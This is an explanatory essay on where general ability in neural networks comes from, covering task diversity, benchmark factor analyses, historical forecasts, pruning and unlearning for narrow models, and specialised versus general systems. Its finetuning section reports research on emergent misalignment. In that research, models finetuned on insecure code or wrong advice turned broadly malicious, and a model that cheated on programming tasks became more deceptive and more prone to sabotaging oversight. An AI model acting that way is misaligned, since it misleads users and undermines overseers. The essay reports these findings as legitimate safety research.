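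The new tasks within the family resembled the old ones because both came from the same distribution. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varies the number of training tasks separately from their spread, which is set by an angle that controls how widely the hidden lists range over the possible directions. A network trained on few tasks fails on all new ones. A network trained on many tasks with similar directions solves only new tasks that point roughly the same way. It also solves tasks far from any in training only when the angle exceeds about 120°, and using longer lists or deeper networks does not change that threshold. Training on a million similar tasks may therefore produce a less general method than training on fewer, very different ones.

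Raventós and colleagues are cautious about extending their results to language. It isn't clear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks or measure their diversity, so nobody can say what M is for 10 trillion tokens or whether it exceeds a threshold. Their networks were also trained directly for in-context learning, since every training sequence was a list of examples followed by a question. Few web pages have that form. Their tasks were equally common and independent of each other, whereas tasks in text differ enormously in frequency and often build on simpler skills.

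In his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen cites CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learn those levels individually and get worse at others, but agents trained on thousands begin to cope with levels they have never seen. This is the same pattern as in the regression experiments, although all the levels belong to one game.

Branwen applies the same reasoning to arithmetic in text. A network can probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method for addition would take up, so for a small body of text, memorising is simpler. But there are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, and text also contains four-digit numbers, prices and dates. A table large enough to cover them all would be far more complex than the general method, so with enough text, the simplest way to predict it is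 to add. This is essentially the trade-off that Wurgaft and colleagues later formalised. For language, though, the explanation remains a hypothesis, because nobody has a formula for the best general method of predicting internet text against which to compare a model.

### One ability or many

A language model that has learned general methods in this way might have a few that work on almost every task, or thousands that each work on a small family of tasks. The difference affects how well its abilities can be predicted. If it has a few, its score on one test predicts its scores on many others, but if it has thousands, each ability may come as a separate surprise.

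Psychologists have asked the same question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, was the cause. His work led to factor analysis, in which researchers start with a table of scores, with a row for each person and a column for each test, and look for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that account for the differences between people. The largest factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in people's scores.

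Several researchers have since done this kind of analysis on language models instead of people. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used the public results of HELM, a collection of language tests. For *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac downloaded scores for 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used newer and harder tests in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. More recent analyses include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

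| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17%, by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66%, by a general factor |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About half, by the first component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75%, by one factor |
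| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, by the first component |

The 2023 study with three factors looks like the exception. It labels them comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next token) and reasoning, and concludes that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic". However, the three factors overlap, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.51. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, a single component accounts for a share of

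(1 + (K − 1) r) / K

of the variance. The average correlation between the 27 tests was 0.56, which by this rough formula would put about 58% on one component. So the data probably contain a strong common factor too, and the method of analysis divided it among three related ones. It was also a small sample. OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere made 17 of the 29 models, many of them versions of one another, and Burnell and colleagues describe the fit of their statistical model as somewhat poor.

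One of their findings is still evidence against a single ability. Instruction-tuned models, which have been finetuned to follow instructions, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting the next token (−0.50). If both depended on one underlying ability, further training should improve both or worsen both.

Ilić and Gignac expected to find several group factors like those found in people. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the statistical model that fitted had only one, which combined reading, writing and specialist knowledge, plus a general factor on which every test depended. Ilić and Gignac call this general factor "artificial general ability" and avoid the word "intelligence", because the scores may reflect achievement (material learned) more than the capacity to solve new problems. Language models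 with more parameters scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns.

### What could produce a common factor

A common factor does not prove a common ability, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out about people in 1916. Suppose there are 100 unrelated small skills, each model has a random half of them, and each test draws on a random 50. Any two tests then share about 25 skills, so their scores correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5. With many such tests, the formula above gives a first component with about half the variance, close to the human figure, even though the example includes no general ability.

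Language models' scores on different tests also rise and fall together for other reasons. Newer models are usually larger, trained on more data, and better at nearly everything. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks on its website, and the figure is not much lower for benchmarks in different subjects (0.68) than for those in the same subject (0.79). But it warns that the wide range of models inflates such figures. One of the benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and two models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

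Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line to each test's scores over time and analysing what was left. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, which is still large, so release dates are not the whole explanation. Other influences would also need to be removed. A company may release a large model and a small one on the same day, and the large one will be better at both history and programming. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and their developers all work to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

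Krakauer also examined what remained after subtracting the common component. Competition mathematics and PhD-level science still went together, as did school arithmetic and short programming problems, but most other pairs were now negatively correlated. He interprets this as specialisation that the general factor had masked. Some of the negative correlation, however, follows from the subtraction itself. When five tests contribute almost equally to the component removed, the remainders for each model must add up to roughly zero, which forces their average correlation to about −1/4. He found −0.24. The pairs that still went together are therefore more informative. His figure for the newest group of models, in which the first component accounted for only 64%, comes from four models and can't support a conclusion, as he acknowledges.

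Epoch AI distinguishes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and developers can only raise that ability, which improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities that each take separate work, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Hotels are an example of the contingent kind. Expensive hotels have better beds, better food and faster lifts than cheap ones, but making the lifts faster doesn't improve the food.

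Its small piece of evidence for the contingent world is the "Claudiness" of the title, a second component that is weaker than the general one. It separates models that are good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks from those that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at one end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five at the other were all OpenAI's. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. Epoch AI regards the heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence, though companies might be buying such data because it improves other skills too.

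A better test would be a benchmark unlike anything in the training data. If scores on it still followed the general component, the deep explanation would have much stronger support. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be unfamiliar, and GPT-5.5 failed it almost completely despite being strong on most other tests. A few months later, GPT-6 Astra solved most of the games. An outsider can't tell whether that came from a general improvement or from training aimed at such games. Epoch AI says its proposed test has the same problem, because nobody outside the companies knows what counts as unusual for a model.

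The evidence is better for prediction than for explanation. Whatever the reason, a model's scores on several tests predict its score on another test of a familiar kind well, but they are less reliable for tasks that no developer has worked on, where prediction would be most valuable.

### The objection from complexity science

In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue that even a very wide range of abilities would not amount to general intelligence. They start from what physicists mean by "emergence". In this sense, a system's behaviour is emergent if a short description can predict it without reference to the system's individual parts, whether or not the behaviour is surprising or appears suddenly. For example, an engineer can predict how a fluid will flow from a few quantities such as pressure and density, without tracking its molecules.

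"Large Language Models and Emergence: A Complex Systems Perspective" distinguishes two ways in which complex behaviour arises. In physics and chemistry, it arises from simple parts following simple rules, which the paper calls "knowledge-out". In brains, economies and language models, it arises when the system absorbs the structure of a complicated environment, which the paper calls "knowledge-in". Training adjusts every weight of a language model to fit an enormous amount of human writing. If that writing already contains an ability, in effect as a program, then the ability is no more emergent when it appears in the model than a function is in software that someone wrote. To show emergence, researchers would have to find a compact representation inside the network that produces the ability.

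Krakauer and colleagues argue that emergent intelligence requires more than having efficient methods. A pocket calculator contains many, but it can't adapt one to a new purpose or recognize that two problems are alike. People do both constantly, with little energy and few examples. A physicist who understands the inverse-square law for gravity can also use it for electric charge, sound and light. Krakauer and colleagues call this doing more with less, and suspect that language models do more with more, like a vast assembly of calculators.

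The regression experiments partly meet the first demand. A network that has switched to ridge regression has replaced thousands of stored tasks with one short rule that works on all of them. This compression leads to generalisation, which Krakauer and colleagues also count as a sign of emergence. Researchers have also begun to identify the circuits responsible. The evidence is weaker for language models. Krakauer and colleagues discuss OthelloGPT, a small transformer that learned from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal picture of the board, but they note that a later study described this picture as a "bag of heuristics". They also mention language models that can extrapolate the behaviour of numerical systems without finetuning, which is hard to explain as recall of similar text.

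The second demand is partly a matter of definition. Their paper appeared before Astra finished most ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer actions than the human baseline, which is one form of economy, although the action count excludes the energy and data used in training. More importantly, predicting what a model will be able to do may not require settling whether it is intelligent. A large enough assembly of calculators would have the same effects on the world, but it would fail differently, because a model that lacks the common principle behind its skills should break down on problems that no single skill covers.

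### Four forecasts and how they have fared

Before any of this evidence existed, several people made forecasts that depended on where general ability comes from. The best-known disagreement was between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008.

Yudkowsky argued that a few deep insights into the design of a mind could be enough to produce general ability. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and are built on much the same plan, yet only humans have reached the Moon. A single small team might find the right design, and if the resulting program could improve itself, it might go from below human level to far above it in weeks or even hours.

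Hanson replied that such leaps have been rare in history, and that innovation mostly consists of many small improvements that spread from one organisation to another. He expected an AI system's knowledge to matter more than its architecture, and thought well of Cyc, a project whose staff were entering common-sense facts by hand. He expected competing projects to borrow knowledge from each other, so that no single one got far ahead and ability grew gradually across the whole economy.

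Yudkowsky and Hanson were each right about something the other had denied. One network with a fairly simple architecture and training method learned to translate, write programs and do mathematics, and nobody had to type in the facts, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But the network needed an enormous amount of content, as Hanson had said it would, and it got this from trillions of words written by people. Several large companies have stayed close to each other, and no small team has taken the world by surprise. Yudkowsky worried most about a system that rapidly improves itself, but that part of his forecast concerns a later stage, and the history of pretraining can't settle it.

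In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that general ability would come from a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, rather than from a single general agent. One service might translate, another might design circuits, and others would develop new services on request. Together they could cover the whole range of human tasks. The collection would become general gradually as services filled in the gaps, and there need not be any moment when one system became general.

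Drexler's model has turned out to be a poor description of how AI is trained. Companies trained one broad model and adapted it, rather than building general ability out of thousands of separately trained networks. Epoch AI notes that a few prominent specialised models remain, such as those that complete lines of code, but that models which try to do everything dominate. Drexler's model looks better as a description of how people use AI. A general-purpose model often works as a bounded service that does one job on request, and developers use specialised models to produce training data for general ones, much as Drexler expected some services to help build others. If we live in Epoch AI's contingent world, he was also right that breadth has to be assembled piece by piece, although the pieces ended up in one set of weights.

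Branwen wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* within months of GPT-3's release. The hypothesis is older and holds that simple units and simple learning algorithms are enough for intelligence if the network, the computation and the variety of experience are all large enough. GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2 and had much the same architecture, but it could learn tasks from a few examples, although OpenAI had not designed it to. Branwen expected the loss to keep falling smoothly as models grew, but he expected abilities to appear less smoothly, because a general method may overtake a memorised one only after enough examples. He admitted that he could not say which abilities would appear when.

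Of the four forecasts, this one has so far best predicted what developers would get from larger models and more data. Later models became far more general without the fundamental design changes that many researchers had thought necessary. But recent gains owe less to size and more to training after pretraining, much of it aimed at particular skills. The regression experiments also show that a larger network can be less general when the data lack variety, because it can memorise more. Branwen included variety in his account, but people who summarise the hypothesis as "bigger is better" tend to leave it out.

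He also quotes the DeepMind researcher Matthew Botvinick, whose group had found networks learning how to learn although nobody had set out to teach them. Botvinick said "you can't stop it," because any system with a memory will do this if reinforcement learning shapes that memory over a series of related tasks.

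## Whether a strong narrow network can be trained without a general one

If varied training tasks make a network general, a developer who wants only one skill could try training a network on that skill alone. This works for some skills; AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein structures without training on unrelated subjects. But the best models for mathematics and programming can also answer questions about Roman history and cooking, and companies that want a model for one field usually finetune a general-purpose model. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) investigate whether some narrow skills require broader training. They would like narrow networks to be possible because these would be cheaper to run, might have fewer dangerous capabilities and might be easier to verify.

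### A skill built from simpler skills

Their main experiment uses *parity*. The parity of a group of bits (zeros and ones) is 1 if the group contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise.

The network receives a string of bits. The first few are control bits, each of which switches on one subtask, and the rest are task bits. Each subtask depends on its own fixed set of task bits, which the network has to discover, and no two subtasks share a task bit. In an atomic task, one control bit is on, and the right answer is the parity of that subtask's bits. In a composite task, several control bits are on, and the right answer is the parity of all the selected subtasks' bits together.

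A small invented example has two subtasks and six task bits, 101101. Subtask A uses positions 1 and 4, and subtask B uses positions 2 and 6.

Control bits 10 (A only): the bits are 1 and 1, so the answer is 0

Control bits 01 (B only): the bits are 0 and 1, so the answer is 1

Control bits 11 (A and B): the bits are 1, 1, 0 and 1, so the answer is 1

The composite answer is also the parity of the two atomic answers, 0 and 1, so a network that can already do A and B has little left to learn.

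The experiment used 64 task bits and four subtasks with four positions each, so the composite task required the parity of 16 bits. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 units. When the training data contained the four atomic tasks and the composite task in equal parts, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within 2×10⁹ samples, and those that succeeded typically needed no more than 2×10⁸. When the data contained only the composite task, 0 of 40 learned it within 2×10⁹ samples. These networks were trained on at least as many composite examples as the others, so having too few of them can't explain the failure.

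A parity is hard to learn because knowing only some of its positions doesn't help predict the answer. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than a coin toss, because the missing bit reverses the answer half the time. Gradient descent therefore has almost no small improvements to follow until the network has nearly the whole answer. The atomic examples let the network find four positions at a time, and there are only 635,376 ways to choose four positions out of 64, compared with about 4.9×10¹⁴ ways to choose 16.

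Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer then computes the four atomic parities and the second computes the parity of those. Networks with only one hidden layer did worse, as this account predicts. Of those with 128 units, 19 of 40 learned the composite task, as did 16 of 40 with enough units to match the deeper networks' parameter count. Both kinds also learned much more slowly than the deeper networks. Even so, they learned faster than networks trained on the composite task alone. They had no second hidden layer in which to combine the atomic results, so some of the benefit of the atomic examples must have another source, which the experiment does not identify.

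"Broad" is relative here, as in the regression experiments. The successful networks trained on only five parity tasks. They needed the prerequisites of the skill, and nothing in the experiment suggests that unrelated tasks would have helped. A developer who knew the prerequisites of programming could in principle train a network on only those, but nobody has a list of them. Writing a hotel booking system, for example, may require arithmetic, English, knowledge of calendars and some familiarity with common guest complaints.

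Michaud and colleagues themselves call the task "fairly contrived". They don't know whether effects this strong occur in real domains, and they point out that self-driving cars don't have to learn from a broad collection of text. Failure within a fixed number of samples also doesn't prove that the composite task is impossible to learn alone. The experiment gives a clear case in which narrow training fails and somewhat broader training succeeds, but it doesn't show whether medicine or software engineering is such a case.

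### Cutting a narrow network out of a general one

A developer could instead start with a general network and keep only the part that does the wanted job. *Pruning* deletes parts of a network, such as individual units together with their connections. To decide what to delete, Michaud and colleagues calculate a score for each group of weights g:

s(g) = | average loss on the wanted task with g − average loss without g |

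They delete the groups with the lowest scores first. Deleting every unit of a language model in turn would take too long, so for large models they estimate the scores from the gradient.

*Distillation* trains a new, usually smaller network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. These probabilities contain more information than the right answers alone. If the teacher gives a badly written 1 a 20% chance of being a 7, the student also learns that the two digits look alike.

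Pruning can separate skills cleanly only if they depend on different units. The *group lasso*, a penalty added to the loss during further training, encourages this:

training minimises L(θ) + λ R(θ), where R(θ) = Σ over groups g of √( Σ θᵢ² for the weights i in g )

Each square root is the length of one group's list of weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two units have two weights each. If the first unit has weights 3 and 4 and the second has 0 and 0, then R = 5 + 0 = 5. If the first has 3 and 0 and the second has 0 and 4, then R = 3 + 4 = 7. The penalty is smaller when the same weights are concentrated in one unit, so training tends to set all the weights in some units to zero, and the developer can then delete those units without loss.

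The researchers first tried this on networks that had learned two families of parity tasks, aiming to keep the composite task of one family and remove that of the other. Ordinary pruning often failed to separate them. After cutting as much as the wanted task allowed, the researchers could often bring back some of the unwanted skill with a little retraining. The amount they recovered varied between networks that differed only in size or random starting weights. When they first trained with the group lasso on the wanted task, they could prune further and could no longer recover any of the unwanted skill.

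The next experiment used handwritten digits. The general network, with two hidden layers of 1,200 units, recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy, and the narrow task was to recognise only the even ones with at least 97% accuracy. For a given network size, pruning needed fewer training examples than distillation or training from scratch. Pruned networks could also reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden units, which the other methods could not do reliably. It was often best to prune the network quickly, accept the damage and then retrain it.

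The language experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, a model from Meta with about a billion parameters, and the narrow task was predicting Python code. Here too, pruning followed by retraining reached a given loss with much less data than training a network of the same size from scratch or distilling one from a model with eight billion parameters. Michaud and colleagues call this finding tentative, partly because they did not adjust the training settings for each size of network, so each method could probably do better. The comparison also leaves out the data already used to train the general model.

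### Where the skills sit

In one test from the Python experiment, a randomly pruned model did about as well after retraining as a carefully pruned one, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to cut out a skill precisely. The researchers removed half of the neurons and 20% of the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and updates. The carefully pruned model did better at first. After about 5,400 steps of retraining, it had recovered the original loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301.

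If Python ability depended on a particular set of units, random deletion should have done more lasting damage. Michaud and colleagues conclude that the relevant features are probably spread over much of the network, as other research on the internals of language models also suggests. But poor estimates of which parts mattered could explain part of the result. Their estimated scores correlated well with the true effect of deleting a neuron (0.80, on a logarithmic scale) but hardly at all for the dimensions of the residual stream (0.05), so that part of the careful pruning was close to random. Michaud and colleagues accept that a better pruning method might separate skills that theirs could not.

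Where a network's skills are located also depends on how the developer trained it. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) studied *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. In ordinary models of this type, the experts specialise in things like prepositions and punctuation, so a page of mathematics uses most of them, and it is hard to separate out the experts needed for mathematics. EMO's training adds the restriction that the router must pick experts for all the tokens in a document from the same pool. Groups of experts then formed around subjects such as health, news reporting and US politics, although nobody had labelled the documents by subject.

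EMO has 128 experts in each layer, and its developers trained it on a trillion tokens. When they kept only the most relevant quarter of the experts for each subject, accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point, and with an eighth of them it fell by about 3. An ordinary model with the same architecture lost about 10 and 15 points. A leading method for choosing which experts to keep did not restore the ordinary model's accuracy, so the separation by subject has to come from training. The complete EMO model was only slightly weaker overall, scoring 0.8 to 1.9 points below the ordinary one on four of five groups of tests and slightly above it on the other. EMO's reduced versions matched or beat models of the same memory size that the developers had trained from scratch.

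However, the developers still had to train a general model to get these narrow ones, and both models are small by current standards. They propose switching off experts in risky fields such as parts of biomedicine, but their tests measure how well a reduced model retains a subject, not whether it has lost other subjects.

A pruned model can also keep abilities that the developer did not select for. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) used translations into four languages to choose which experts to remove. The pruned model maintained its performance on Russian, Mandarin and Spanish too, although none of them had influenced the choice, and it could still translate in the opposite direction. It had kept something closer to a general ability to translate than to four language pairs, so the examples used for pruning do not mark the limits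 of what the resulting network can do.

### Checking that the other skills are gone

A smaller network is not necessarily a narrower one. Michaud and colleagues tested their pruned language models only on Python, and they list this as a limitation. Such a model might still answer a fair number of questions about unrelated subjects, such as Rome.

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, did run tests outside the chosen subject. Their method leaves the network at full size and tries to make it forget everything except one field. The model generates varied text, and training then pushes its predictions on that text towards giving every token the same probability, which is as close to knowing nothing as a language model can get. At the same time, ordinary finetuning on medical or mathematical examples preserves the wanted field. The combined loss is

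L = λ · L(forget) + (1 − λ) · L(retain)

where λ balances the two aims. These are the results for the largest of their four models, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, when they kept medicine:

| Test | Before | After | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical multiple choice | 51% | 48% | Varies by test |
| School arithmetic | 71% | 0.4% | About 0% |
| General knowledge | 44% | 23% | 25% |
| Easy science questions | 76% | 48% | 25% |
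| Everyday physical reasoning | 77% | 64% | 50% |

Arithmetic disappeared almost completely, but much science and everyday reasoning survived. Sasaki and colleagues examined one of the smaller models and found that many of the questions it could still handle were close to medicine, such as those about biology or healthy living. Fields are not sharply separated inside the network, so keeping one also keeps some of the fields related to it.

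The forgetting was not permanent either. The method had reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, to almost zero, but the rate rose to about 40% after the researchers finetuned a narrowed model on 400 ordinary instructions. They conclude that their method suppresses harmful abilities without fully erasing them from the weights. A network narrowed this way stays narrow only as long as nobody trains it further, and its developer can't guarantee that after publishing the weights.

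Sasaki and colleagues also trained networks with random starting weights on the retained examples alone. These networks never learned to produce basic language and scored close to 0%. This resembles the parity result in a real domain, but the evidence is limited because the medical set contained only about 52,000 instructions, far too few to teach a network English. The experiment shows that a specialist must learn general language from some source, but not whether a very large medical library would be enough.

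### Finetuning on one subject

Finetuning is the usual way to make a specialist model. It deletes nothing from the original model, so most of the model's other abilities remain. Finetuning can also change how the model behaves on subjects that don't appear in the finetuning examples.

In the best-known case, Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025 on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that contained a security hole. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the finetuned model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the model. "Emergent" refers to the unexpected spread from one subject to others and has nothing to do with the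 model's size.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that finetuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did finetuning on insecure code presented as educational material. Security holes alone were therefore not enough to cause it, and the apparent purpose of the code seems to have mattered. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open programming model.

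Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, repeated the experiment in eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. In each field they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers, finetuned GPT-4o on one kind of answer, and tested it on 44 questions designed to reveal malice or encouragement of illegal and unethical acts. Wrong answers in every field produced broad misalignment, and correct answers did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model finetuned on bad car maintenance advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, and it is also harder to spot in a dataset.

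Their explanation is that the model learned during pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. Strengthening a villainous character lowers the finetuning loss because it makes bad car advice more likely, but it also affects what the model says about other subjects, such as banks. To test this, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after finetuning, and narrowed these to the ten with the strongest influence on misalignment. The most influential one responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it made the finetuned models behave better.

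Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Increasing a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million pretraining documents from the web for text related to these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Changing a model's behaviour by intervening on a feature is stronger evidence than a correlation, although several features are involved and no single one accounts for the misalignment in every finetuned model.

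A competing explanation is forgetting. Developers add safe behaviour late in training, and further finetuning on almost anything may wear it away. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) finetuned models on chemistry answers written by people on a question-and-answer website. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some. Forgetting would explain this well, whereas it is hard to see why good chemistry answers would make a model act like a villain. But Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found just as strong an effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so forgetting may contribute but can't be the whole explanation.

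Developers want finetuning to teach a model the intended task and change nothing else. Zhang and colleagues tried to achieve this by finetuning a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several different schedules for the learning rate (the size of the training steps). None produced a model that had learned the advice equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. Earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, which they cite, found that training reaches general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one subject. This resembles the regression networks that replaced thousands of stored tasks with one rule, since "give bad advice" is a simpler change than "give bad advice about money and good advice about everything else".

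These experiments are harsher than ordinary finetuning. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an objection by Minder and colleagues that training only on narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and that researchers should mix in ordinary examples. The OpenAI researchers tried mixtures of good and bad answers. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% of the answers were insecure. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Further training on 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misaligned answers to 0.1%, and the same number of good health answers reduced them to 0.5%. When the researchers trained a model that cheated on real programming tasks, it did not become broadly malicious, but it did become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

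Distillation can pass such changes on. In one experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers finetuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code and then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, and trained a student model on the remaining sequences. The student could become misaligned too, although its training examples contained only numbers.

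## Specialised systems against general models on the same task

Besides finetuning a general-purpose model, developers can specialise a system by designing its architecture around a task, training it on data from a single field, or writing a search procedure that generates many candidate answers and picks the most promising. Researchers have tested specialised systems and general-purpose models on a few of the same tasks. General-purpose models have done very well at programming and mathematics, but badly at predicting protein structure, forecasting weather and playing chess.

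### Competitive programming

The most detailed comparison is OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Its starting point is o1, a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, OpenAI built a specialised version called o1-ioi. It continued o1's reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and added a hand-designed selection procedure:

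1. Split each problem into the subtasks for which the IOI awards points, and generate 10,000 programs for each.
2. Have the model write test inputs, run every program on them, and group together the programs that give identical outputs.
3. Rank the groups with a learned scoring function and with penalties for failed tests. OpenAI tuned the penalties on problems from earlier years.
4. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, the contest's limit, starting with the hardest subtasks.

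o1-ioi entered the contest under the same conditions as the human contestants and scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection procedure, the score would have been 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The candidates therefore included enough good programs for a gold medal, but the procedure could not pick them out.

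OpenAI later ran a more general successor, o3, on the same problems. The model generated about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. These scored 396 points. During training, o3 had developed part of a contest procedure that nobody had written for it. It often wrote a slow, simple program as well as a fast one and checked that their outputs agreed.

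OpenAI also estimated ratings on CodeForces, a website that hosts programming contests:

| System | What OpenAI added | CodeForces rating | IOI 2024, 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | General reasoning training | 1673 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi, model only | Further training on programming | 1807 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi with a simple filter | Rejection of programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | Not reported |
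| o1-ioi, complete | The full selection procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | Much more reinforcement learning | 2724 | 396 |

Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points. This advantage lasted about one generation of models, as o3, without the hand-designed procedure, was rated 510 points above the specialised o1.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of generality, because OpenAI trained o3 with far more compute than o1. OpenAI also used a newer version of o3 for the IOI problems than for the CodeForces rating. The newer version had more recent training data, although OpenAI checked that this data did not include the problems. OpenAI reported no result for o3 with o1-ioi's selection procedure, or for a specialised model trained with as much compute as o3. o3's reinforcement learning also presumably included plenty of programming. The experiment shows that a learned strategy can replace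 a hand-designed one, but not that broad training beats narrow training when both use the same amount of compute.

Researchers also returned to hand-designed procedures, this time with open-weight models, and their results suggest that specialisation can still make up for a weaker starting model. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, combined grouping, ranking and a submission schedule, much as o1-ioi had, and reached gold-medal level at IOI 2025 with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a procedure with up to 50 rounds per subtask and 40 candidate programs per round, where later rounds use the judge's verdicts on earlier ones. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) specialises the data, finetuning, reinforcement learning and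 search procedure together.

### Mathematics

In 2024, Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems in the International Mathematical Olympiad. One of them, AlphaProof, writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a finetuned version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million ordinary problems into Lean statements, and AlphaProof trained by reinforcement learning on about 80 million formal problems. When it met a hard problem in the contest, it narrowed its focus by training further on variants of that one problem.

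AlphaGeometry combines a language model with a symbolic engine that derives everything that follows from a set of geometric facts. The engine can't introduce new points, which many proofs need, so the language model proposes one whenever the engine gets stuck. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaGeometry's developers generated artificial proofs as training data because there were too few human-written ones. For AlphaGeometry 2, they extended the formal language to more kinds of problem and made the engine faster.

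AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score, although some solutions took up to three days and people had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

A year later, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, a gold-medal score, with proofs in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. Google DeepMind had given its model a collection of good solutions and some hints about Olympiad problems. The problems were different from the previous year's, and specialised systems had improved too. Harmonic reported a gold-medal result in 2025 for Aristotle, a system that writes its proofs in Lean. General models had matched the specialised systems, but the 2025 results don't show that they had surpassed them.

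OpenAI reports that in 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and that it has helped solve open problems. AlphaProof has no comparable score, because FrontierMath problems require a final answer that a computer can check, whereas AlphaProof needs a formal statement to prove.

A correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound, so formal proof checking is still useful. Human graders can read six Olympiad solutions, but experts may need months to check a long research proof. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) says that with Lean, the compiler verifies the proof instead of the neural network. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* claims that this completely eliminates false reasoning, but Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement. If someone has mistranslated the original problem,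 the system may produce a valid proof of a different theorem.

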